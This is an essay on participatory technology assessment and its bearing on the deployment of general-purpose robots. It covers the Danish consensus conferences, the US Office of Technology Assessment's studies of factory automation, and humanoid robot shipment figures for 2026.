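# Participatory technology assessment and the deployment of general-purpose robots

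## Technology assessment, citizens' panels and general-purpose robots

Technology assessment is the organised study of a technology's likely effects on society, carried out to inform public decisions. The practice began in the United States in the 1960s, and in 1972 Congress created the first parliamentary office for it. In participatory technology assessment, lay citizens or affected groups deliberate and give their conclusions, alongside experts or instead of them. Public authorities have since assessed nuclear reactors, mobile networks, driverless cars and robots, with or without public participation.

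General-purpose robots are a late addition to that list. Makers shipped tens of thousands of them in 2026, mostly human-shaped. Whether an assessment office or a citizens' panel could affect how fast they come into use, and on what terms, depends first on what the office or panel does and who has to act on its conclusions.

### Assessors, panels and the people who commission them

An engineer who has to span a river compares a suspension bridge with a drawbridge, while a technology assessor first asks whether the town needs a crossing at all and whether a ferry would do. This example comes from the TAMI project's book (Europäische Akademie, 2004). The Europäische Akademie, a German institute that studies the consequences of technology, coordinated the project. Twelve organisations took part, including the Danish Board of Technology and the British Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology.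 The project ran from 2002 to 2003 with European Commission funding, according to ITAS's *Technology Assessment in Europe. Between Method and Impact (TAMI)*.

The TAMI group defined technology assessment as a process, part science and part organised discussion, that helps the public and politicians form opinions on the social aspects of science and technology. This definition gives assessors only an advisory role, leaving decisions to parliaments and other established institutions.

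Early assessors hoped to supply the facts and leave value judgements to politicians. An early American definition, which TU Delft's *Traditional and modern Technology Assessment* quotes, described assessment as providing "a balanced appraisal to the policy maker". According to the TAMI group, this separation failed because assessors already make value judgements when they choose which effects to study and what standards to judge them by. Participatory methods hand some of those judgements to the public. Critics objected that mixing lay discussion with research might weaken the research, and that a handful of participants cannot speak for everyone else. Choosing participants by lot reduces the second problem but does not eliminate it.

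*Designing Participatory Technology Assessments* (Kaplan, Farooque and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes between experts, who study or develop a technology; stakeholders, who have an interest in the outcome and already have channels such as lobbying; and citizens, who have no formal stake. By these definitions, a robotics engineer is an expert, a warehouse workers' union is a stakeholder, and a retired teacher chosen by lottery is a citizen. A process that consults only experts and stakeholders can be thorough and still leave out most of the people who will share pavements and shops with the robots.

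Four kinds of body do most of this work.

| Body | Who takes part | Who usually commissions it | What it delivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parliamentary technology assessment office | Staff analysts and outside experts, in some countries members of parliament | A legislature | Studies of effects and policy options |
| Consensus conference | About 10 to 25 lay people, who question experts in public | A technology assessment body | A joint written report |
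| Citizens' assembly | Usually 50 to 200 people, chosen by lot, over several sessions | A government, parliament or council | Recommendations on which members have voted |
| Public dialogue | Members of the public in workshops | A ministry, agency or research funder | An account of what people think after discussion, with no decision |

The categories overlap in practice. Members of parliament carry out the assessments themselves in France and Finland, while the Dutch and Swiss parliaments rely on outside organisations. An assessment office can also run panels, as the Danish Board of Technology did when it began holding consensus conferences in the late 1980s. The Swiss centre, TA-SWISS, uses both studies and panels because they provide different information. A study sets out a technology's opportunities and risks, while a panel, according to TA-SWISS's *Why technology assessment?*, shows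 what advantages and drawbacks citizens see in it and where they think action is needed.

### Collingridge's dilemma

Timing is a problem for all four. To avoid a technology's harms, people have to know what the harms are and be able to change the technology. David Collingridge argued in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) that these two conditions seldom hold at the same time. While a technology is young, a legislature can redirect it cheaply but has little evidence to act on. As the technology is used, evidence accumulates, but people also come to depend on it. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, describes constituencies that form around a technology and have an interest in keeping it. By then, Collingridge wrote, "change has become expensive, difficult and time consuming" (quoted by Evgeny Morozov in Edge's *What Is Your Favorite Deep, Elegant,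 or Beautiful Explanation?*, 2012).

A hospital group might redesign its wards, rosters and supply contracts around robot porters and then learn that the robots cause falls. It could easily have refused them in the first year, but nobody knew about the falls then.

The TAMI group's experience fits the pattern. The Europäische Akademie reports that assessors have their best chance of prompting further inquiry before a product reaches the market, and that once firms have invested, policy makers rarely see a reason to prolong the debate. A second opportunity can come late, when opposing interests have blocked a decision. Politicians may then welcome a study or a panel, if only because it lets them postpone the decision.

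Collingridge's remedy for the dilemma of control was corrigibility, meaning a preference for decisions that are easy to reverse if they prove mistaken. A one-year permit for robots in a shopping street is more corrigible than a twenty-year concession. An assessment body that cannot yet predict the robots' effects could still recommend the shorter permit. In *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, Genus and Stirling revisit his work for its relevance to accountability and public engagement with science.

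### Pace and conditions

Public decisions can affect the pace of robot deployment or its conditions. Pace means when, how quickly and in what numbers robots come into use. Conditions are the terms of use, such as safety tests, permitted places, human supervision, data rights, liability and agreements with workers.

Galbot, a robot maker, and Meituan, a delivery company, have moved their joint project in Chinese pharmacies from pilot to regular operation. If a regulator had kept the project at the pilot stage for another year, it would have slowed the pace of deployment. A rule that a pharmacist must be on the premises and able to stop the robot would set a condition on deployment, but the companies would still decide how many pharmacies to include.

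Conditions often still slow deployment. If every robot needs its own supervisor, the buyer saves little on wages and may order fewer machines or none. A panel may therefore affect the number of robots deployed without ever discussing it, and a body whose only aim is safer robots should expect somewhat fewer of them, at least at first.

### Three kinds of effect

The TAMI group defined impact as any change in the knowledge, opinions or actions of the relevant people in a debate over technology. The Europäische Akademie sorts these effects into three categories and lists 21 roles an assessment can play, with five under raising knowledge, nine under forming attitudes and opinions, and seven under "initialising" action.

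Suppose an office studies injuries around warehouse robots. The study adds to knowledge if legislators learn from it how the injuries happen. It changes opinions if an employers' federation and a union that had refused to meet now accept a common description of the problem. It leads to action if the labour inspectorate then lowers the speed limit for robots near people.

A speed limit on robots directly changes what happens in a warehouse, while knowledge and public opinion matter only if they lead to a decision. Firms buy and use robots under whatever laws, permits, insurance and labour agreements apply. A better-informed legislator changes none of these until she votes, and a shift in public opinion changes none of them until officials, buyers or unions respond to it. The process leading to these decisions can fail at any stage.

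TAMI's action heading is broad. Four of its seven roles are further study of the problem, a new orientation in policy, new ways of governing and wider public debate. A parliament that responds to a report on robots by ordering another report has therefore acted in the TAMI sense, even if the deployment of robots doesn't change. The other three roles come closer to deployment: narrowing the policy alternatives, putting innovations into practice and passing legislation.

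Assessors also have less control over action than over the other effects. They have methods for gathering evidence and running a discussion, but none for passing a law, and politicians would think it illegitimate if they tried. The TAMI group warned that it would be naive to expect to trace an assessor's insight through to a final decision, because policy makers also receive a great deal of other advice. They more often absorb a new way of seeing a problem than follow a study as a guideline. A law's resemblance to a panel's recommendation is therefore weak evidence of uptake (the adoption of a conclusion in a law, budget, permit or other decision). A minister's written acceptance of the recommendation is better evidence, although the minister may have intended the measure anyway.

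Much depends on the mandate, which is what the commissioning authority has promised to do with the conclusions. Clients of technology assessment usually make no advance commitment, according to the TAMI group, so a project has to produce results that are hard to ignore. Some projects end before they produce any. An American network that includes Kaplan and colleagues had designed and scheduled five citizen deliberations on nuclear waste for the Department of Energy, but a new administration came in and the project ended before any citizens had met.

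### Does the human form make a robot general-purpose?

A general-purpose robot is a mobile machine that can do many different physical tasks with little or no reprogramming. Humanoid robots are the best-known kind. Many investors and journalists now treat the two terms as nearly synonymous, but roboticists dispute this.

Stanford University's *The Stanford Emerging Technology Review 2026* (2026) points out that people have designed the physical world around their own bodies, so humanoid robots should fit into more of it than robots of any other design. The review also notes that other kinds of robot handle materials or do repetitive assembly more effectively, and that copying the full range of human movement adds cost without guaranteeing better work. It adds that a human shape raises expectations that the robot may not meet.

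Lemaignan, Moon and colleagues (2026), in *Responsible Humanoids*, are more sceptical. For most roboticists, they write, "humanoid" describes a shape and the engineering problems that come with it. The public has come to associate the word with the promise of a generally useful machine, a shift they attribute to media portrayals and business storytelling as well as technical progress. They found few real uses, and named Agility Robotics, whose robots move bins, as one of the only companies with a specific use.

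The sceptics seem right on the narrow point that a robot's range of tasks depends on its hands, its control software and the data behind that software, although a human shape does get it through doors and up stairs. Galbot also sells a wheeled robot with two arms for heavy loads in factories and warehouses, which a regulation limited to robots with legs would not cover. Market researchers, however, count humanoids, so their figures have to serve as a proxy for all general-purpose robots.

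### Robots in use at the end of 2026

Makers shipped more than 16,000 humanoid robots between July and September 2026 and more than 38,000 in the first nine months of the year, according to figures from the market research firm Counterpoint Research cited in Infox.ru's *Мировые поставки гуманоидных роботов превысили 38 000 экземпляров* (2026). The firm had counted 16,000 for the whole of 2025 in *Global Humanoid Robot Installations Reach 16,000 Units in 2025*. Its rival Omdia put the 2025 total at about 13,000, Ngo (2026) reported in *China dominates global humanoid robot shipments in 2025, outpacing US rivals*.

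Humanoid robot shipments are clearly rising, but counts for the first half of 2026 differ by a factor of two. Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Shipments Soar Nearly 300 Percent YoY in H1 2026* (2026) gives just over 22,000. ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) reports a count of 19,100 by Smart Analytics Global and a claim by a Chinese industry alliance that Chinese makers alone shipped more than 30,000. The research firm IDC counted nearly 25,000, according to *Humanoid Robot Shipments Jump 432%, China Has 95% Market Share* (Koetsier, 2026). *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units* (Tao and Zhang, 2026) reports that another Chinese industry body put the country's shipments above 40,000. The lower range is probably safer, because the three research firms' counts are fairly close together, while the much higher figures come from two industry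 bodies with an interest in a large number.

Sources agree that Chinese companies make nearly all humanoid robots. IDC puts China's share of shipments at 95 per cent, and TechNode's *Chinese Makers Accounted for More Than 97% of Global Humanoid Robot Shipments* (2026) puts it slightly higher. In the third quarter AgiBot held 28.8 per cent of the market, Unitree 26.1 and UBTECH 19.8, with Booster Robotics and Galbot at about 5 per cent each. According to Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* (2026), AgiBot announced that it had built 20,000 humanoids in total by September. Outside estimates of its shipments since the start of 2025 add up to roughly 19,500, which is close to AgiBot's figure, though analysts may have got their numbers from the company.

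Announced targets and forecasts are another matter:

- UBTECH raised its 2026 target for its Walker S factory robots from 2,000–3,000 to 5,000.
- Toyota plans to put 400,000 humanoids into its plants worldwide, according to Infox.ru, which gives no completion date. That is more than ten times what all makers together shipped in nine months.
- Counterpoint Research forecasts more than 50,000 shipments for 2026 as a whole, which the nine-month total makes plausible.
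- IDC (2026) expects more than 510,000 a year by 2030.

Prices have fallen a long way. Stanford University put average selling prices as high as $200,000 in 2024. When Lemaignan and colleagues wrote their paper, published in March 2026, Unitree was selling its small G1 for about $16,000, which a university or an events company can afford. The G1 sells mainly for research and education, so its price is a poor guide to what a factory pays for a machine that lifts loads all day.

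Most of the robots are not yet doing the work that worries unions or excites manufacturers. Counterpoint Research estimates that in the first half of 2026 more than 60 per cent went to entertainment, research and the production of training data, and about 19 per cent to service and guidance, which includes shops. Manufacturing took 13 per cent and warehousing 5 per cent, together about 4,000 machines. In TechNode's report, over 70 per cent of shipments are for industrial and commercial use, but "commercial" may well include robots hired out for shows. A Counterpoint analyst said that industrial and logistics projects were still mainly experimental in the third quarter, and expects wider use in the first half of 2027.

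Growth in that quarter came mostly from shops, amusement parks and public transport. Stanford University's review expected contact with the general public to come last, after structured factory work, because it demands the most dexterity and safety. Public-facing uses probably came sooner because greeting visitors takes little dexterity. Even so, many people will first meet a humanoid as customers or passengers, in places where labour inspectors have less authority.

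Few general-purpose robots are used in homes. Counterpoint Research's published shares leave at most about 3 per cent for everything outside its named categories, though those categories may include some household machines. UBTECH has launched a brand for companionship, education and entertainment at home. Cost, short battery life and safety concerns still hinder everyday household use.

In Collingridge's terms, general-purpose robots are still an early technology, since their main uses are unsettled and their effects on work are barely visible. But groups with a stake in the technology are already forming. Unitree has listed its shares in Shanghai and made a profit of 387 million yuan in nine months. In 2025, the South Korean government announced an investment of one trillion won (about $710 million) to lead the world in humanoids.

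It is harder to establish how much of the robots' work still depends on remote operators. Counterpoint Research sorts shipments by use, so a robot that guides visitors counts the same whether it runs on its own software or a worker steers it. Remote operation is certainly central to training the robots. According to Stanford University's review, developers typically record people steering humanoids through tasks and train the control software on the recordings. The largest collections hold about a million recorded episodes, which is very little compared with the trillions of words and word fragments used to train a language model. Part of the fleet therefore exists to produce such recordings, and Counterpoint Research describes shops, including unmanned pharmacies, as important places to gather training data.

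## The Danish consensus conferences, 1987 to 2011

In the mid-1980s, gene technology in Denmark was at much the same stage as general-purpose robots are now. Companies such as Novo and Carlsberg hoped to profit from it, its effects on nature were largely unknown, and members of parliament faced considerable public alarm. Parliament set up the Danish Board of Technology in 1986, initially for a limited period, and expected it to spread knowledge about technology, give politicians assessments they could use, and draw on recent Danish experiments in research done with the people affected. This account comes from EPTA's *Comparative Table of Parliamentary TA Institutions*, a survey by the network of European parliamentary assessment bodies.

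The Board became known abroad for the consensus conference. *Consensus Conference*, a guide by the British participation charity Involve, traces the method to a form of assessment developed in American health care in the 1960s, which the Danes then reworked. Participedia, an online collection of participation projects, counts more than 20 Danish conferences between 1987 and 2011.

### From topic to final document

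The Board chose its own topics. Under its 1995 Act parliament and the government could propose subjects, but the Board's governors decided, and no member of parliament could be a governor. The Act, which Folketinget's *Forslag til Lov om ophævelse af lov om Teknologirådet* (2012) reprints, also told the Board to favour methods that bring individual members of the public directly into an assessment. (Folketinget is the Danish parliament.)

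The Board then appointed a planning committee for each conference. It usually consisted of six to eight experts from different disciplines (Blok 2007, *Experts on public trial*). The committee approved the briefing material, which a science journalist often wrote, and drew up the list of experts from which the lay panel would later choose. Health Canada, which described the method for its own officials, says the committee also defined the broad scope of the debate.

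The panel had about 14 to 16 members, though it was sometimes smaller. Participedia describes them as selected by lot, but the Board also considered social background and tried to screen out applicants who were experts in the subject. Participedia lists 13 members for the conference on infertility in 1993, 11 for gene therapy in 1995 and 14 for city noise in 2000.

Members met for two preparatory weekends. They got to know one another, worked through the briefing material, wrote their questions and picked the experts to answer them. In an ordinary hearing, by contrast, the organiser or a committee chair decides what to ask.

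The conference followed, usually from a Friday to a Monday. The experts answered the panel's questions before an audience, and the panel then withdrew to write, often late into the evening. Instead of voting, members talked until they had a text that all of them could accept. *The Danish Consensus Conference* (2026), a critical evaluation of the method, distinguishes this from both majority decision and bargaining. According to the Board's own description, reproduced in the Co-Intelligence Institute's *Consensus Conference*, the final document went to the members of parliament. They had no duty to reply, because the 1995 Act made the Board only an adviser.

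A panel member gave up about eight days. The conferences cost little by the standards of public research, although Involve lists expense among the method's weaknesses. The Board's entire state grant for 2011 was 10.5 million kroner, about €1.4 million, and it had to cover studies, parliamentary hearings and publications as well as any panels.

### Gene technology and the animal experiments of 1987

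The first conference, in 1987, dealt with gene technology in industry and agriculture. Parliament was considering a 500 million kroner biotechnology research programme at the time, and it decided not to fund the genetic manipulation of animals. On its face, this is the best result any Danish panel achieved, since it put a condition on public money while the technology was still young.

The condition appears in Folketinget's *Betænkning over Forslag til folketingsbeslutning* (1987), the report that parliament's research committee signed on 7 May. The programme could not support experiments in the genetic manipulation of humans or higher animals, though it could fund work on the cells of higher animals. The ban covered only the programme's own money, so a company could still pay for animal experiments itself, subject to any other rules.

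The record of the final debate two weeks later, Folketinget's *Anden (sidste) behandling af beslutningsforslag nr. B 44* (1987), offers some evidence of how much the panel contributed to this. Two members who discussed the exclusion did not mention a lay panel. Jytte Hilden, a Social Democrat, said that the thought of "fantasy animals" had terrified people at countless gatherings she and her colleagues had attended around the country. She said the change had come about partly because members had had time to discuss things. The committee's chairman, from the Socialist People's Party, said that anyone who feared the programme would produce fabulous beasts could now stop worrying.

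One speaker, Elisabeth Bruun Olesen of the small Left Socialist party, referred to a conference on gene technology that the Board had "just held", almost certainly this one. She reported that the participants had disagreed about gene technology, but that they all had doubts after hearing so many questions go unanswered. She drew no conclusion about animals from this. She wanted parliament to hold a proper public debate before it funded any particular projects, and her party opposed the programme.

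The only member who cited the conference used it to argue for a delay, which she did not get. The education minister, Bertel Haarder, was pleased that the programme had lost so few months and expected it to be running at full speed from the summer.

The exclusion had other reasons, too. In 1986 parliament had already banned the release of engineered organisms into the environment, though the environment minister could grant exceptions in special cases, as The Scientist's *Danes Ban Genetic Release* reported. Two months before the committee signed its report, the environmental group NOAH had sent the committee a list of fields that needed no more public money. The list included livestock, because commercial interest there was already strong. NOAH also raised ethical objections to cloning and to growth hormones for cows.

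The timing is also uncertain. If on 21 May the Board had "just held" its conference, the panel may have finished either before or after the committee signed its report. If it finished after, its document cannot have caused the exclusion, although committee members might have heard about the preparatory weekends.

On this evidence, the conference probably strengthened a caution that parliament already had. It might have done more, since politicians do not name everyone who has influenced them. The usual account is that parliament did what the panel told it to do, but the main evidence for this is that parliament acted after the panel spoke.

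The affair expanded the Board's work. In 1987 the committee gave it three million kroner for public information and technology assessment on biotechnology, with six million to follow in 1988 and more after that. The committee's chairman counted the Board's much stronger position among the gains his party cared about. Members could evidently agree to pay for more discussion even when they were unsure what to think of a panel's conclusions.

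### Environmental economics in 2003

Sixteen years later the Board asked a panel to judge environmental economics, in particular the practice of putting a price on nature so that officials can compare a policy's costs and benefits. The government elected in 2001 favoured this approach. It had promised "more environment for money" and had created an institute to carry out such analyses. The institute's director was the statistician Bjørn Lomborg, well known for his attacks on environmentalists.

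Blok attended the conference, analysed its documents and interviewed the project's coordinator. The panel heard 19 experts, nine of them economists, and concluded that the method was useful if economists stated their uncertainties openly and worked with other disciplines, and if politicians made the ethical decisions themselves. The panel summed up its view, which differed from the government's, as "money isn't everything—our environment is precious".

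Parliament's environment group never discussed the statement. The coordinator told Blok that this lack of interest was disappointing and untypical. Blok attributes it to the firm positions the parties had already taken and the government's commitment to the method. He adds that press coverage and interest among environmental professionals may still have had some influence, but he did not try to measure it.

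The animal exclusion of 1987 required little sacrifice from the biotechnology programme's supporters, and it calmed voters who might otherwise have objected to the whole programme. The 2003 panel, by contrast, was in effect asking ministers to qualify a policy on which they had campaigned. The situation of a panel on robots would similarly depend on whether the government was still choosing its policy or had already promised a robot industry.

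### Did parliament take notice?

Two cases are too few to show how much the conferences mattered in general. Joss (1998) studied this more systematically in *Danish consensus conferences as a model of participatory technology assessment*. He surveyed members of the Danish parliament by post, interviewed some of them in depth, and used a representative opinion poll to find out whether the public knew of the conferences. He concluded that participation should help elected institutions assess technology, not replace their assessment. He also thought it was more likely to work where it could connect with a strong and articulate civil society.

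His design is well suited to showing whether politicians noticed and valued the panels, but less suited to showing whether a law would have been different without one. The 1987 debate fits his point about civil society, because NOAH and people at many local meetings had already raised the same worries with members of parliament by the time the panel reported.

Some foreign admirers claimed much more for the panels than Joss did. The sociologist Anthony Giddens wrote in 2007 that Danish panels' findings routinely entered parliamentary discussion and had directly influenced decisions. In *Nations at ease with radical knowledge*, Horst and Irwin (2010) quote him and disagree. They found it very hard to identify recommendations that had gone straight into public policy, though they accept that the Board had wider influence across all its activities.

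Few of the Danish panels' recommendations were adopted. Horst and Irwin think that counting adopted recommendations misses much of the point, because the conferences also expressed an idea of Denmark as a country that settles difficult matters through open discussion among equals. They may well be right, and that may be a good reason to hold the conferences. But someone who wants to know whether a panel can change the terms on which a hospital buys robots still needs to know how many recommendations were adopted.

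### Framing, forced agreement and Danish politics

Critics have objected that experts shape the outcome before the panel meets, since they settle the scope, approve the briefing and propose the witnesses. The 2003 conference gives this objection some support. The Board wanted to avoid a for-or-against debate about environmental economics, so it asked about the method's strengths and weaknesses, and the briefing began from the assumption that the method's influence would grow. Blok thinks this framing is an important reason the panel answered "yes, but" and not "no". He also found it curious that the list of experts included no ecological economist, although Denmark had several.

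The Board's defenders can reply that the panel writes its own questions and chooses among the witnesses. In 2003 the panel clearly did not simply defer to the economists. According to the coordinator, members lost some respect for them because they seemed unable to listen. The panel took over parts of an environmental sociologist's testimony almost word for word, and gave weight to a natural scientist who spoke about dangers nobody has yet thought of. Both could argue with the economists on technical points, but the economists could easily dismiss as too vague the witnesses who spoke only about ethics. Blok therefore advises organisers to look for experts who combine technical and ethical knowledge.

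The reply is weaker when people dispute the premise of the question. A panel that hears varied witnesses can reject any one witness's advice, but it will find it harder to reject the question. A hospital that asks citizens how it should introduce robot porters has already told them that the porters are coming. *The Danish consensus conference model in Switzerland and France* compares two panels from 1998, a Swiss one on electricity and a French one on genetically modified food, and likewise finds that the democratic content of such events depends heavily on how organisers first frame the issue.

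Critics have also objected to seeking consensus at all. People who have spent several days together and must produce one text by morning are under pressure to drop whatever divides them. Horst and Irwin cite two scholars of science policy, Ulrike Felt and Brian Wynne, who asked why agreement should help policy makers more than a clear account of where people still disagree. The political theorist Chantal Mouffe goes further, holding that conflict is unavoidable in democratic politics and that any consensus must therefore leave somebody out.

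Blok argues that the conferences are valuable because they bring disagreement among experts into the open, and he calls them "expert dissent conferences". In 2003 a sociologist proposed a discount rate of zero. The discount rate is the percentage by which economists reduce the value of future costs and benefits, and a high rate makes damage in the distant future count for very little. Her proposal forced the economists to argue about the rate in public, and the panel then reported that they disagreed among themselves. Bruun Olesen's account of the 1987 conference also supports Blok's view, since the panel agreed only on its doubts and so hid little disagreement.

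This answer covers disagreement among the experts, but the critics are at least as worried about disagreement among the citizens. The panel deliberated in private and kept no record, so outsiders cannot tell what a minority gave up to reach the common text. Votes or a minority statement would show this, but they would also make it easier for a minister to dismiss the result as divided, which is presumably one reason organisers like consensus. Consensus does not guarantee that politicians will listen. Denmark's Council of Ethics, an expert body that also aimed at consensus, often failed to reach it, and politicians usually disregarded its advice even when it succeeded.

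Horst and Irwin themselves question whether the method can work outside Denmark. They trace its appeal there to N.F.S. Grundtvig, a nineteenth-century priest and politician who thought that ordinary people, through conversation and a shared education, could understand the common good better than the learned. In this tradition, a lay person can speak for the whole community, while an expert is tied to a specialism. In a country where citizens lack that sense of a common "we", people may not accept that 15 strangers can speak for anyone else.

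However, by Blok's count, organisers had held about 50 consensus conferences around the world by 2002, in countries as different as Japan and New Zealand. The method clearly works outside Denmark in the sense that citizens turn up, learn the subject and write a sensible report, as Horst and Irwin accept. This does not mean that anyone acts on the report, but the Danes had no great advantage in that respect.

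Britain tried the method in 1994, on plant biotechnology. According to Times Higher Education, the Science Museum and a public research funder, the Biotechnology and Biological Sciences Research Council, brought together 16 lay people, who spent two weekends drafting seven questions and three days discussing them with experts before an audience. The Open University's *Consensus conferences* describes the conference as one of the first British attempts to involve the public in decisions about science; earlier efforts had mainly tried to inform people. The British organisers had copied the Danish panel without the Danish Board's link to parliament. They could not change the rules for growing or selling engineered crops, so any effect on those rules depended on persuading somebody else.

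### The end of the Board's public status

In his 2002 New Year's speech, the new prime minister, Anders Fogh Rasmussen, attacked expert committees as "arbiters of taste" that stifled popular debate, and his government's first list of bodies to close included the Board of Technology. Horst and Irwin note the irony that the Board existed to give lay people a voice against experts. The Board survived with a smaller budget.

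Consensus conferences had fallen out of regular use several years before the political decision in 2011 to end the Danish Board of Technology's funding. When Horst and Irwin published their article in 2010, the latest conference they knew of had taken place in 2005 as part of a larger European project, and the Board had no plans for another.

That decision came on 15 November 2011, in an agreement on research spending between all the parties in parliament. They raised the research reserve for 2012 by 300 million kroner, to 986 million, and paid for part of the increase by cancelling the Board's grant. This saved about ten million kroner a year, roughly one per cent of the reserve. *Danish Board of Technology threatened with closure* (2011), a notice from Vetenskap & Allmänhet, a Swedish group that promotes public engagement with science, praised the Board as a pioneer, but no party was willing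 to save it. The Social Democrats and the Socialist People's Party, whose members had welcomed the Board's larger role in 1987, were now in government and signed the agreement.

The Board kept its legal status for a few more months. The government introduced the abolition bill in February 2012. The official text of the repeal, Lovtidende's *Lov om ophævelse af lov om Teknologirådet* (2012), is dated 18 June, and the repeal took effect two days later.

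The stated reason was money for research, but such a small sum suggests that parliament had also lost interest. EPTA's survey attributes this to a decade of hard division between left and right, which had reduced demand for independent assessments. Calls for parliamentary hearings in particular had fallen sharply over five years. EPTA is a network with an obvious sympathy for assessment bodies, but its explanation is plausible, because a party that expects to decide with its own bloc has less use for a neutral report than one that must negotiate across the chamber. The United States Congress had already closed its own assessment office in 1995.

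On 20 June 2012 a non-profit foundation took over the Board's name and work. Its income comes from commissions and grants, and it expected a turnover of about nine million kroner a year, close to the grant that the old Board had lost. It initially planned to work more for decision makers outside the national parliament and to use its methods on problems in which technology plays a smaller part. *Lost in Translation* (Skovrup, 2017) describes one such project, a study of how Denmark should divide its land between competing uses, which the foundation carried out with Aalborg University and funding from the Velux Foundation. The foundation has also worked on robots.

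According to Participedia, the foundation still tries to reach parliament, along with companies, voluntary organisations and the general public. It can propose a panel to any of them, but each project now needs a funder. The old Board could put an awkward question to citizens on its own initiative, as it did in 2003, when the government would probably have preferred it not to. The foundation has rules to limit its funders' influence, but these protect a project only after a funder has agreed to it.

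## The US Office of Technology Assessment and factory robots, 1981 to 1995

The United States Congress set up the Office of Technology Assessment 14 years before the Danish parliament created its own assessment office, and other governments later imitated the US office. It worked with analysts, outside experts and interested parties, but did not use panels of citizens chosen by lot. Between 1982 and 1986 it published five studies of factory automation and people who had lost their jobs. Three discussed advance notice of job losses or new technology, and in 1988 Congress passed a law requiring notice of large layoffs. The office is therefore a useful test of whether expert assessment influences a legislature more than the Danish panels did.

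### Requests, panels and options

The Technology Assessment Act of 1972 required the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) to give Congress "early indications of the probable beneficial and adverse impacts" of technology. The chair of any committee could request a study, including on behalf of the senior minority member. Staff checked whether they had the resources and whether interest was broad and bipartisan, and the director then took a proposal to the Technology Assessment Board. The Board had six senators and six representatives, split evenly between the parties. It decided whether the study went ahead and reviewed the result before its release. This account comes from *The OTA Legacy*, the office's CD-ROM archive of its work.

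Unlike the Danish Board of Technology, the office had a governing board of sitting politicians. This probably made it harder for the office to raise awkward subjects but meant that a committee was usually waiting for the report, though the committee had no duty to act on it.

For each major study, the staff assembled an advisory panel of experts and stakeholders, which met two or three times to suggest approaches and criticise drafts. Staff wanted a wide range of views and, unlike the organisers of a consensus conference, did not try to bring the members to agreement. Nearly 5,000 outsiders a year took part in panels and workshops. The Office of Technology Assessment said these contacts helped it compare the views of technically trained people with those of lay citizens, but it recruited people for their knowledge of the subject or their interest in it.

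The robot and displacement studies that discussed policy set out options, gave arguments for and against each, and left the choice to Congress. This suited an office that served both parties, but it also makes the office's influence hard to trace. If a report's options include new laws, more research and no change, almost anything Congress does afterwards will match one of them.

### The workshop of July 1981

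On 31 July 1981 the Office of Technology Assessment held a workshop on industrial robots with 20 participants. They included Joseph Engelberger of the robot maker Unimation, managers from Ford and General Electric, officials of the car workers' and machinists' unions, and several Wall Street analysts. The office's *Exploratory Workshop on the Social Impacts of Robotics* (1982) summarises what they said. Participants generally agreed that factories and other workplaces would probably use robots heavily by the end of the decade. They also agreed that any major effect on jobs before then would come from automation as a whole, including computer-aided design and computerised control of production.

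Estimates of the number of robots in Japan ranged from 3,000 to more than 47,000, depending on whether the count included simple machines for moving material. The office warned that the definition of a robot might determine which firms a government programme helped.

Computer scientists were already describing a future "general purpose robot" that would move around, perceive its surroundings and plan its own actions. Some estimated that, with enough research money, they could have a flexible, intelligent robot on the market within the decade. It would move freely in an unstructured environment and do many tasks with little reprogramming. The Office of Technology Assessment was more cautious. It expected commercial versions of such abilities in perhaps one or two decades, and widespread use later still. Even this was optimistic, since makers of general-purpose robots are still trying to develop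 these abilities in 2026.

A legislature that prepared in 1982 for the kind of robot computer scientists described would have been decades early. The background paper listed issues such as unemployment, job quality, training and foreign competition, but offered no policy options. The Joint Economic Committee, two Senate committees and a House subcommittee on labour standards then requested a full assessment.

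### How to forecast a robot's effect on jobs

The Office of Technology Assessment's interim memorandum, *Automation and the Workplace* (1983), dealt mainly with how to make such forecasts and with the state of industrial training. Its first question was how fast firms would adopt the technology. Economists generally expected slow adoption, because firms avoid scrapping equipment early. When adoption is slow, ordinary staff turnover absorbs much of the change. One exception was West German printing, where the number of printers fell by 21.3 per cent between 1970 and 1977 while output per hour rose by 43.5 per cent.

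It then distinguished new products from new production processes. A new product can create a market and new jobs, while a new process often lets a firm make the same output with fewer people. But a firm whose sales are growing may still keep all its workers. A job forecast for car plants therefore needs to account for demand for cars as well as the use of welding robots.

Robots were also scarce. An industry association counted fewer than 5,000 in the United States in 1981, whereas American metalworking plants had more than 2.6 million machine tools by the late 1970s.

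### The 1984 report and the people on its panel

The Office of Technology Assessment published the full assessment, *Computerized Manufacturing Automation*, in April 1984. Researchers carried out 18 case studies for it, four on working conditions and 14 on training programmes. The office also commissioned a survey of education and training and held workshops on labour markets, the technology and the firms that sold it.

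The advisory panel had 24 members. Three came from the car workers' union, the machinists' union and the AFL-CIO, the American trade union federation. Others came from Cincinnati Milacron, which made robots, and from large manufacturers such as IBM and Deere. Another member, Bernard Sallot, had run the robot industry's trade association. Harley Shaiken, a researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, sat on the panel and worked on the study as a contractor.

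The Office of Technology Assessment observed that labour organisations represented only about a fifth of the workforce and that most other workers had no focused way to voice their concerns. Non-union workers had no representative on its own panel either, since the only members who answered to workers were union officials. A panel chosen by lot might have included a non-union welder or a clerk, though both would have known less about production than the people who attended.

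### Forecasts for employment and working conditions

The office expected no massive change in national employment during the rest of the 1980s. Robots and related machines were still immature, and few firms used them widely. It did expect automation to worsen unemployment for particular people and regions, especially the metalworking areas around the Great Lakes and in the mid-Atlantic states. It called the possible long-term effect on the number and kind of jobs "enormous" but gave no date or figure.

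Demand would rise for engineers, technicians, mechanics and machine installers, and fall for clerks, machine operators, labourers and most craft workers. Machine operators and labourers together had held just over half of all manufacturing jobs in 1980, while engineers had held less than three per cent. Few displaced workers could expect jobs with the makers of automated equipment, because those firms employed few production workers.

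The report gave working conditions nearly as much weight as employment. Robots could take over dangerous and unpleasant tasks, and the office thought managers and engineers could deal with the physical hazards that remained. It was more worried about boredom and stress. In the case studies, skilled operators of computer-controlled machine tools who did not write the programs found the work much less challenging than running a conventional machine. Some maintenance workers were under heavy stress because each hour of stoppage was so expensive. The effect on workers depended a good deal on how managers divided up the work, so the same machine could increase or reduce a worker's control over the job.

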